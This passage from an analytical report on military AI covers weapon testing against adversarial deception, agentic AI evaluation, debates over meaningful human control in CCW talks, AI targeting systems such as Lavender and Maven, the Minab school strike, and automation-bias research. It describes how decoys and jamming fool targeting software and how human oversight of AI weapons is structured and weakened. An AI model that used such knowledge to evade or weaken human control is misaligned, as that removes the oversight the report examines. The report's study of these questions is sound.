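The statistics above assume that missions resemble a random sample of the trials, but an enemy chooses tactics deliberately. If one disguise in 1,000 fools a weapon, an enemy who discovers it can use it every time. A weapon with a 0.1% failure rate in tests might then fail almost every time it meets that enemy. Testers can hire people to play the enemy and look for such tricks, but a real enemy may still find one they missed.

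Soldiers also fall for decoys, and enemies can jam ordinary weapons. The ICRC points out that users of precision-guided bombs already need to understand the guidance system, because smoke can interfere with a laser and false signals can mislead satellite navigation. Users of autonomous weapons also need to understand how the weapon selects targets. An enemy gains more from each trick against these weapons, because a trick that fools one munition tends to fool others running the same software.

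Interaction with enemy systems is probably the hardest condition to test, because a force can rarely obtain its opponent's latest software for trials. Two automated systems that each work properly alone may still react to each other in ways that risk escalation as well as strikes on the wrong targets.

### Current test guidance and its limits

American guidance covers many of these problems, but in separate documents. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's rules for buying software to an imagined AI targeting programme. The core rules call for continuous testing, automated data collection and reusable test scripts. They are less specific about how to judge software whose results vary, establish the conditions in which it works, and test it when those conditions change. Supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office fills these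 gaps, so the study rates the combined coverage as "explicit". This rating applies to the written rules and does not measure how well programmes follow them.

Established testing methods are less adequate for agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own information and tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use such software to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They identified eight assumptions behind established methods, all of which agentic systems weaken, including that a system's behaviour is repeatable and that old test results remain valid.

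An agent that remembers earlier work may behave differently a week after its test, even if nobody has updated it. Several agents may each give a valid answer that conflicts with the others. If each step of a 20-step task had an independent 1% chance of error, the whole task would finish without an error only 82% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because each uses the result of the one before, so testers have to examine whole tasks as well as single answers.

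Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims that such a system is safe to field. More mature methods may support narrower claims, for instance that a system stays within a defined mission, obeys limits enforced while it runs, and varies by a known amount between runs. The researchers also want test evidence to have expiry conditions and someone to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Their study assessed methods and did not measure how often any military system fails.

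Outsiders can seldom check such failure rates for weapons, because states usually keep legal reviews secret. A government could publish the number of trials and failures without revealing how a weapon works. Publishing the exact test conditions would be riskier, since an enemy could look for untested conditions. More modestly, France has proposed that states exchange information about their review procedures and agree on best practices.

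## Meaningful human control: what it requires and why it is demanded

Testing and legal review can show a commander how a weapon is likely to behave, but they do not settle how much influence people should keep over the use of force once the weapon is in service. Most participants in the CCW talks accept that people should keep some influence. They have disagreed for more than a decade about what people must control, how closely, and until when.

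### Three phrases for the human role

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews. In 2013 the group began publishing papers that called for a legal requirement of meaningful human control over individual attacks. It chose the word "meaningful" to exclude token involvement. The group objects both to machines that apply force with no human control and to people who press a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the group, said that control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and someone who is accountable for the result.

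The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly among diplomats, partly because it was easy to understand and vague enough for governments with different positions to accept. It also let diplomats discuss what people should do without first agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous.

The United States uses a different phrase. A 2012 Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon, without controlling what it does afterwards. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the United States added that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that automation sometimes carries out a commander's intention better than manual control. For example, a homing missile is more likely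 than an unguided one to hit the ship its operators chose.

However, the term "appropriate" sets no minimum. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy paper from ARI, argues on grounds of military effectiveness that Congress should set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal decisions.

The CCW group's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines the two approaches. It left open whether people must oversee each strike directly or may sometimes exercise control beforehand. The chair put this question to delegations in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The draft did not include the word "meaningful". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the September talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

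### What the control paragraphs require

A November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the CCW expert group had softened this. Its draft describes such judgement and control as "needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. It then lists measures by which states "should" ensure it:

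- A person within a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example because they have limited the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
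- The weapon operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

No item on this list requires anyone to watch the weapon or approve a strike. A loitering munition that nobody can call back could meet all five if its area and duration were limited and it had a self-destruct mechanism.

In the last week of talks, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, records Israel's objection that the original phrase, read as a single concept, suggests continuous human control while the weapon operates. Portugal said that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked states to attach "human" to both nouns.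 Britain replied to Portugal that armed forces also control weapons through technical and organisational measures, so the essential point is that people make the judgments those measures carry out.

A proposal from Ireland would have gone further by requiring that people remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this requirement contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds.

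The ICRC told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. That is compatible with much of what Israel and Britain said. The remaining disagreement was over whether the listed measures are compulsory. The ICRC regards all of them as required, with details that vary from case to case, whereas Canada said they were not cumulative obligations.

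The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The table draws on Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and on the chair's explanations in United Nations transcripts.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
| Ethical considerations | Part of the human assessment | Removed |
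| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Required in the July 2026 draft | Removed |
| Design and development | Covered along with use | References removed |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States to refrain | Removed |

Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text covers only IHL, while earlier drafts covered international law in general. The chair's summary uses a slightly broader phrase than IHL, "international law applicable in armed conflict".

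The loss of technical terms such as predictability and explainability probably matters most for control, because people cannot direct a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee. In another United Nations transcript, Mexico defends the terms as a foundation of meaningful human control, and Ukraine says any responsible user must care about them. Britain accepted predictability and explainability but pointed out that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. Australia proposed a sensible compromise requiring systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the requirement that survived is that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

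States also disagree about what they adopted. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said just before the adoption that the references to control create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance but wants each state to choose the form that control takes. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

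### Tracking and tracing

The diplomats listed measures without explaining why, together, they amount to control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory to explain this. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people control their actions if whatever produces those actions responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to whole systems of people, machines and procedures, and set two conditions for human control.

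The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One can test this by asking whether the system's behaviour would change appropriately if the facts changed. If a commander wants to strike a lorry because it carries rockets, a system that meets the condition would hold its fire if the lorry were carrying refugees instead. A mine fails this test because its fuse responds to weight, which has little to do with why the soldiers laid it.

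The tracing condition requires that someone in the history of the system's design and use can properly answer for what it does. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. A signature from an officer who had never learned how the weapon selects targets would not be enough. (This has little to do with the "traceability" that the CCW group deleted, which, as Britain explained, means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output.)

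On this theory, control does not depend on how close a person is to the trigger. A weapon could satisfy both conditions without an operator if it is designed well, and bad design could make it fail both even when an attentive operator is present.

The theory is less clear about whose reasons count. A weapon that carries out a commander's wish to massacre villagers tracks that commander's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that only morally relevant reasons count, but then users of the theory need to agree on which reasons those are. The law of war could supply a minimum list. Tracking also comes in degrees. A weapon may respond to a change of vehicle but not to a white flag, and the theory sets no threshold for how much tracking is enough.

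### Three roles and a sliding scale

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini try to fill that gap. They derive three roles for people from the main objections to autonomous weapons:

- As a *fail-safe actor*, a person prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm.
- As an *accountability attractor*, a person is involved closely enough for criminal law to hold them responsible if the weapon does something unlawful.
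- As a *moral agency enactor*, a person ensures that a moral agent, and so not a machine, takes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single level of control suits every weapon. Control at the planning stage alone, which the Dutch government has advocated, would leave a weapon unrestrained for hours after launch. A ban on all autonomy would outlaw guns that shoot down missiles, which few people object to. They therefore use a scale of five levels, adapted from Noel Sharkey:

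1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement.

The required level of human control depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states could agree on exceptions. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive weapons that target objects. Level 3 might be enough against people in places without civilians, such as the high seas, because someone can still check whether the target is wounded or surrendering. Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm would need control closer to levels 1 and 2. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the area and time were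 so small that each strike could still be traced to a human decision.

This proposal would reverse who benefits from diplomatic deadlock. States that want new limits now need everyone's agreement, but under a strict default, the states needing it would be those that wanted to use a loitering munition at level 5. This appeals to supporters of regulation, but it also makes military powers unlikely to accept the default.

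### A gun, a drone and an approval screen

Three cases show how far these definitions agree. The first is a ship-defence gun that its crew can stop. If the gun's radar detects a missile six kilometres away flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds, which is too little time to check several missiles that arrive together. If "control over individual attacks" means a decision about each missile, the gun does not meet that definition.

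The gun does better under the two theories. Far out at sea, almost anything that flies fast and low towards a warship is a missile, so the gun's behaviour tracks the crew's reason for switching it on. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept supervision at level 4. Near an airport, the same gun might fire at a passenger aircraft, and 20 seconds would be a poor safeguard. The crew's most important form of control is deciding when the gun is on and which part of the sky it covers.

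Suppose an operator marks a lorry on a drone's video feed, and jamming cuts the radio link when the drone is 300 metres from the lorry. At 20 metres a second, the drone arrives 15 seconds later. As in other last-mile targeting, a person has chosen the target only if the software cannot switch to another lorry. If it cannot, the attack resembles artillery fire, since nobody can call back a shell either. Amoroso and Tamburrini place weapons that lock on to a preselected target at level 1. Tracking is weaker than it was with the link, though, because an operator would steer away if children ran up to the lorry, and the software might not notice them.

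Designers could let a drone finish its attack only if it still recognises the marked object and the operator marked it within, say, the last 20 seconds. Otherwise the drone would break off the attack, though an enemy could exploit this by jamming the operator's link to the drone early.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, citing the *New York Times*, write in Asia Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that an AI system chose the precise target on the approach, probably propane tanks. This does not establish that the drone had lost its link to its operator, but drones that can choose a target this way no longer need a link for the final approach.

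More human control over the aim point would probably not have saved anyone. People had already chosen to attack a petrol station, and a pilot watching a video feed might have aimed at the same tanks. Definitions of human control concern who directs the force, and a person can still use force unlawfully.

In the last case, an operator spends a few seconds approving each strike. This system is at level 3, above the ship's gun. Because a human operator intervenes, it falls outside the CCW group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and the control paragraphs do not apply to it. Yet it closely resembles Article 36's example of a person who presses a button when prompted. If the operator would have approved a bus as readily as a rocket launcher, the approval does not track what the target is. The operator also may not understand how the software chose the target, so responsibility might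 trace more naturally to the commander who set the pace.

A few seconds can be enough for an operator to exercise meaningful control over a decision if they have watched the same building for two days. Control depends on what the operator knows when deciding and whether they can realistically refuse. Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's errors in such jobs.

### Does lawful judgement need a person?

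The most common argument for requiring human control comes from the law of war itself. Schwarz and Dorsey give a version of it:

1. The law requires judgements about each attack, such as whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
2. These judgements are qualitative and depend on the context.
3. Machines can measure and calculate, but they cannot make qualitative judgements.
4. Therefore people must make them.

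Critics usually attack the third premise, since software may come to judge as well as a good military lawyer. Supporters can answer that the law places its duties on people, as the December 2025 draft confirms, so a commander who took good advice from a machine would still hold the duty. This answer is sound, but it does not show how much commanders may rely on software, given that they already rely on staff to check targets.

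A bigger problem is that the argument's conclusion is about judgement, while the demand is for control. A commander could weigh everything carefully, launch a munition and have no further influence over it. The argument supports control only if the facts may change before the strike, and the likelier such changes are, the more control it supports. A ship's crew that switches on its gun as missiles approach can judge the situation just once, but a commander who sends a munition over a refugee road for four hours needs either a way to intervene or much tighter limits.

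### Would anyone be responsible?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory follows rules that neither its maker nor its operator has set, so it may be unfair to blame either of them. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007:

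1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limitations and it then made choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the commander does not control those choices.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
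5. Nobody is therefore responsible, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

It is better to hold commanders responsible for their own decision to use an autonomous weapon than to rely on the doctrine of command responsibility. Under that doctrine, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander deploys such a weapon only where conditions make its use permissible, and that a commander who deploys it anywhere else is to blame. Johannes Himmelreich adds that a commander can control a risk without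 controlling each result. Himmelreich holds that commanders control an outcome if some order of theirs would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen without that order.

Suppose a munition destroys a bus that it has mistaken for a rocket launcher. If tests had shown that it confuses the two and the commander sent it to a bus route anyway, the commander is responsible. If the manufacturer hid those tests, the manufacturer is to blame instead. But if everyone tested and planned carefully and the error was still a complete surprise, there may be nobody to blame. Some accidents with ordinary weapons are also nobody's fault, so premise 1 would condemn much of conventional warfare if it required a culprit for every death.

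State responsibility covers some of the remaining cases. A state answers for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation if they break the law, even when no individual is guilty of a crime. State responsibility helps less with unexpected errors, which may not break any rule, unless states agree to pay regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini also object that compensation cannot replace criminal trials, which condemn the conduct of particular people.

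The gap is therefore narrower than Sparrow suggests, but it could widen in practice. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an unpredictable weapon makes both harder to prove. Several people may each have contributed a little, and each can blame the others. Stop Killer Robots (2026) concludes that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Such control gives a particular person the knowledge and power that blame requires. Naming an officer as responsible without giving them either would only make that officer a scapegoat.

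### Does killing by machine offend dignity?

Unlike the two previous arguments, the argument from dignity would not lose much of its force if machines became accurate and predictable. Sparrow, building on work by Thomas Nagel, holds that even enemies in war owe each other recognition as persons. Someone who decides to kill must therefore be able to grasp what a human life is worth and to decide against taking it, and a machine can do neither. When a machine selects a person as a target, nobody has decided that this person should die, and this wrongs the victim even if the strike is lawful.

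One objection is that the same reasoning would condemn much ordinary warfare. Gunners who shell a trench do not consider the individuals in it, and many never see them. Defenders of the argument can reply that the gunners at least decided to attack the people in that trench, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon chose only a category of target. That difference is real, but it seems too small to justify such a large moral distinction. Some defenders may instead accept that distant shelling is also disrespectful, and argue against making warfare even more so.

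The complaint that killing by machine disrespects the victims is about the people who hand the decision to a machine. Burri therefore doesn't answer it by objecting that a machine shows no disrespect when it kills, any more than a lion does when it hunts. A stronger reply appeals to what the victims would want. If a machine would kill five civilians where soldiers would kill ten, the five survivors have good reason to prefer the machine. Anyone who still insists on human decisions must say how many lives that form of respect is worth. Soldiers also kill out of hatred or boredom, which shows little respect for the dead.

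Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only some weapons. It applies fully to those that target people, weakly to those that target crewed vehicles, and not at all to guns that shoot down missiles. It gives stronger support to a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which the ICRC and Human Rights Watch want, than to a general requirement of human control. States have so far declined to include that ban, and the adopted text no longer mentions ethical considerations.

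### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, the designer of the ethical governor, argues that autonomous weapons might eventually respect the law of war better than people do. Soldiers commit abuses when they are afraid, angry or frustrated. Machines have no such emotions and no need to protect themselves, and they might also aim more precisely. If autonomous weapons therefore killed fewer civilians, a rule that kept people in control would lead to more civilian deaths. In September 2026, Russia told other CCW states that these weapons could significantly reduce harm.

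As evidence of how people behave, Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. But these abuses mostly happen face to face, in searches and patrols, and a loitering munition would not replace soldiers in house searches. The survey is therefore little help in estimating how many unlawful air or artillery strikes a machine would prevent.

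How many civilian deaths could be prevented by removing emotion depends on what causes them. If anger and fear cause 10% of these deaths and misidentification causes 50%, removing emotion can prevent at most 10%, and a machine that misidentifies slightly more people would cancel the gain. Emotion can also restrain soldiers, who may pity a prisoner or refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A machine that reliably obeys orders will carry out an unlawful one unless someone has programmed it not to. Arkin acknowledges that recognising targets well enough remains a daunting problem.

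To test the claim, researchers would have to compare soldiers and machines in the same situations, counting surrenders and injuries separately. If soldiers wrongly attacked protected people in 1% of engagements and machines in 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 engagements for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that machines and people make different kinds of mistakes, so a person might still catch errors made by a machine that was better on average.

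Total civilian harm also depends on the number of strikes, not just the harm per strike. Suppose soldiers make 1,000 strikes that kill an average of 0.2 civilians each, or 200 in total. If machines halved that rate but were cheap enough for commanders to order 3,000 strikes, 300 civilians would die. Evidence for Arkin's claim would have to include how often commanders used force once they had the machines.

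The comparison should also include a third group: soldiers who have the same sensors and software but keep the final decision. They would have the machine's precision, and they would have less to fear because they would be working far from the enemy. If they harmed as few civilians as the machine did alone, the humanitarian case for removing them from the decision would fail, and supporters of autonomy would have to rely on its military advantages in speed and resistance to jamming.

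## Human approval of machine recommendations

Many soldiers already use decision-support systems but make the final decision themselves. Armies defend these systems by arguing that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. How many mistakes people catch depends heavily on what they can see and how long they have to look.

### How software narrows the choice

A decision-support system shapes a decision before anyone sees its output. It first fuses data, linking records that seem to concern the same person, vehicle or place. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) lists drone video, radar, satellite pictures and text among the feeds that Project Maven combines. A fused record might join a telephone number from one source to a name from another and an address from a third. If the telephone has changed hands, the record points to the wrong person, even though each part was once correct.

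The software then scores the candidates. In a 2023 talk that the *Guardian* later reported, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described one method. Analysts start with a group of known militants, and the software ranks other people by how closely they resemble the group, for instance in whom they contact. Staff choose the score above which someone deserves a closer look. Because the score measures resemblance, a doctor who often phones fighters may get a high one.

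A system that recommends targets may show its reviewer only some of the results. Suppose it scores 50,000 buildings and shows the top 200. The reviewer can reject any of these, but cannot tell whether the next building on the list would be a better target, or how many of the 200 would drop out under a stricter threshold. The file on a building may include a confidence score and a clear picture without mentioning that the picture is seven years old or that another agency disagrees. Even a careful reviewer would probably approve such a file.

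### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has reportedly used two AI targeting systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender rates people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that a machine produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year produced by analysts in Gaza before then. The army confirms that the Gospel helps its analysts produce targets quickly, but nobody has published an error rate for it.

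Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 and marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, the army reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% had links to militant groups. It then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying data. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

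The officers also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order at the start of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, which supports part of this account.

The army denies the central claim, that it uses AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The two accounts may describe the same software, since a database that links people to militant groups can easily serve as a list of suspects when analysts are short of time. But the only evidence of how often officers followed the software without checking is the testimony of a few anonymous witnesses.

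At the reported error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 names would include 3,700 wrong ones. The true number may be higher, because the sample was apparently checked for links to an armed group, and a civil servant with such links may still be a civilian. The error rate may also be higher than average among names near the threshold. For example, if the 10,000 highest-scoring people were 95% likely to be militants and the next 27,000 were 88% likely, the whole list would be about 90% correct. But an officer who lowered the threshold to include the second group would add people with a 12% chance of being wrongly listed.

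One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or about nine working years. The shorter check would miss most kinds of error. A reviewer who only confirmed that the target was a man would notice if a militant's telephone now belonged to his sister, but not if it belonged to his brother.

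### Maven in the war on Iran

The American campaign that began on 28 February 2026 was even faster than the one in Gaza. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The Maven Smart System supported almost all the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). It lets planners click, drag and drop in a single program, and this reduces work that took hours or days to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

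Maven also contains language models from outside companies. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that the US government said in a legal brief that Maven also uses Grok, another language model, in operations against Iran. These reports don't establish what the models contributed to any particular strike. "Suggesting" a target could mean finding a new one or moving one that analysts had listed years earlier to the top of the queue.

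There is little public evidence that Maven makes strikes more accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since these figures were published. The figures also cover only the recognition of objects in images, and strikes can go wrong in other ways.

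Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm increased after American forces introduced the software in December 2017, but the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year, so the increase cannot be attributed to Maven alone. In Barisha, Syria, in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed while most American surveillance was focused on the nearby compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home.

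The US military rejected the survivor's claim and has not released the results of a second review. If the survivor is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly inferred that it was a threat. When a tool finds more vehicles, people have to make more of these inferences, often with little time.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that at least 123 children died. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that there was still no complete list of the dead.

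The Pentagon has not published its findings, so the explanations come mostly from unnamed officials. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists old intelligence, old satellite pictures and reliance on AI-assisted targeting as causes. Other reports add that officers ignored warnings.

The evidence that the intelligence was out of date is the strongest, because outsiders can check it. The school's building once belonged to a naval base. Satellite pictures described by The Philadelphia Inquirer in March show walls separating it from the base since 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. By 2018, according to Torpey, the school had playground markings and a football pitch, and it later had its own website and a label on Google Maps. An American analyst noticed and recorded changes in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder reports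 that people reviewed the building several times without updating the entry.

The evidence that officials ignored warnings is weaker. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", repeatedly disregarded warnings to recheck old intelligence. The sources said these warnings appeared in the platform for developing targets. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it before the strike.

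According to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported by Torpey, the site went into the AI system Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day of the campaign. Some users at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

The last two accounts are hard to reconcile. If a platform was already displaying alerts about old data, its users had little reason to take the lack of a warning as reassurance. Perhaps the people who built the target files saw the alerts, but those who later chose from the finished list did not. Or perhaps there were so many alerts that officers began to ignore them. These problems would need different remedies, which is one reason to publish the full report.

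Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision. These statements can all be true even if reliance on Maven contributed to the deaths, because a person who approves a target based on an incorrect record still makes the final decision.

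Semafor's sources blame people for the strike on the school. They have a good case about the original error, because the target record was out of date before Project Maven began in 2017. The Decoder adds that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Staff working more slowly from the same record, without new pictures, might also have struck the school.

Staff working more slowly would have had more chances to find the mistake. According to Torpey, the pace of the opening assault reduced the time for extra confirmations. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90% over several years, including from ten people to one at Central Command. No one from these teams reviewed the site before the launch. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions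 that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing tasks. If he is right, Maven could have contributed to the strike without malfunctioning.

### What the inquiries have established

By 11 March, a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike, officials told The New York Times (2026). On 19 May, the head of Central Command said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In early July, sources told CNN that nobody had ordered a further review, a standard step in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, KEYT reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. President Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible.

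A United Nations fact-finding mission published its own report in September. According to Torpey, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target and had been reckless about the risk of hitting a civilian object. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission could not determine what individual officers knew, and the Pentagon holds most of the evidence on that question.

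### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, which psychologists call an error of commission. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which is an error of omission. Anyone who assumed that the Minab record was current because Maven did not flag it as out of date made an error of omission.

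In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight using reliable instruments, and gave some of them an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to mention, while students with only the instruments missed 3% of them. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

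Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, depending on their group, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

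This suggests that a short introductory course might do more harm than good by making wary soldiers overconfident. However, the study compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training anyone. Its participants were members of the public, for whom a wrong answer had no consequences.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel more serious in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, participants imagined operating an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice was useless. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in most cases.

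If someone is right 70% of the time and gives way to the machine in 60% of disagreements, regardless of whether they were right, their accuracy in those cases falls to 46% (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), which is worse than tossing a coin. The task in Holbrook's study was deliberately difficult, so participants had some reason to seek help. But the result also undermines the popular remedy of making people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, because Holbrook's participants did that and still gave way.

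Bad advice from a machine can mislead experts too. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received only sound advice. The averages include the three cases on which both groups received sound advice, so the errors probably lowered scores on the other three by about twice that difference.

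Doctors reviewing a written case are in a very different situation from officers choosing targets in a war. Officers may know the area well and have colleagues to consult, but they also work under more pressure. The experiments give good reason to expect that people will miss many of a targeting system's errors, but they can't establish what percentage would be missed in a real headquarters. No army has published that figure.

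### Too much trust, and too little

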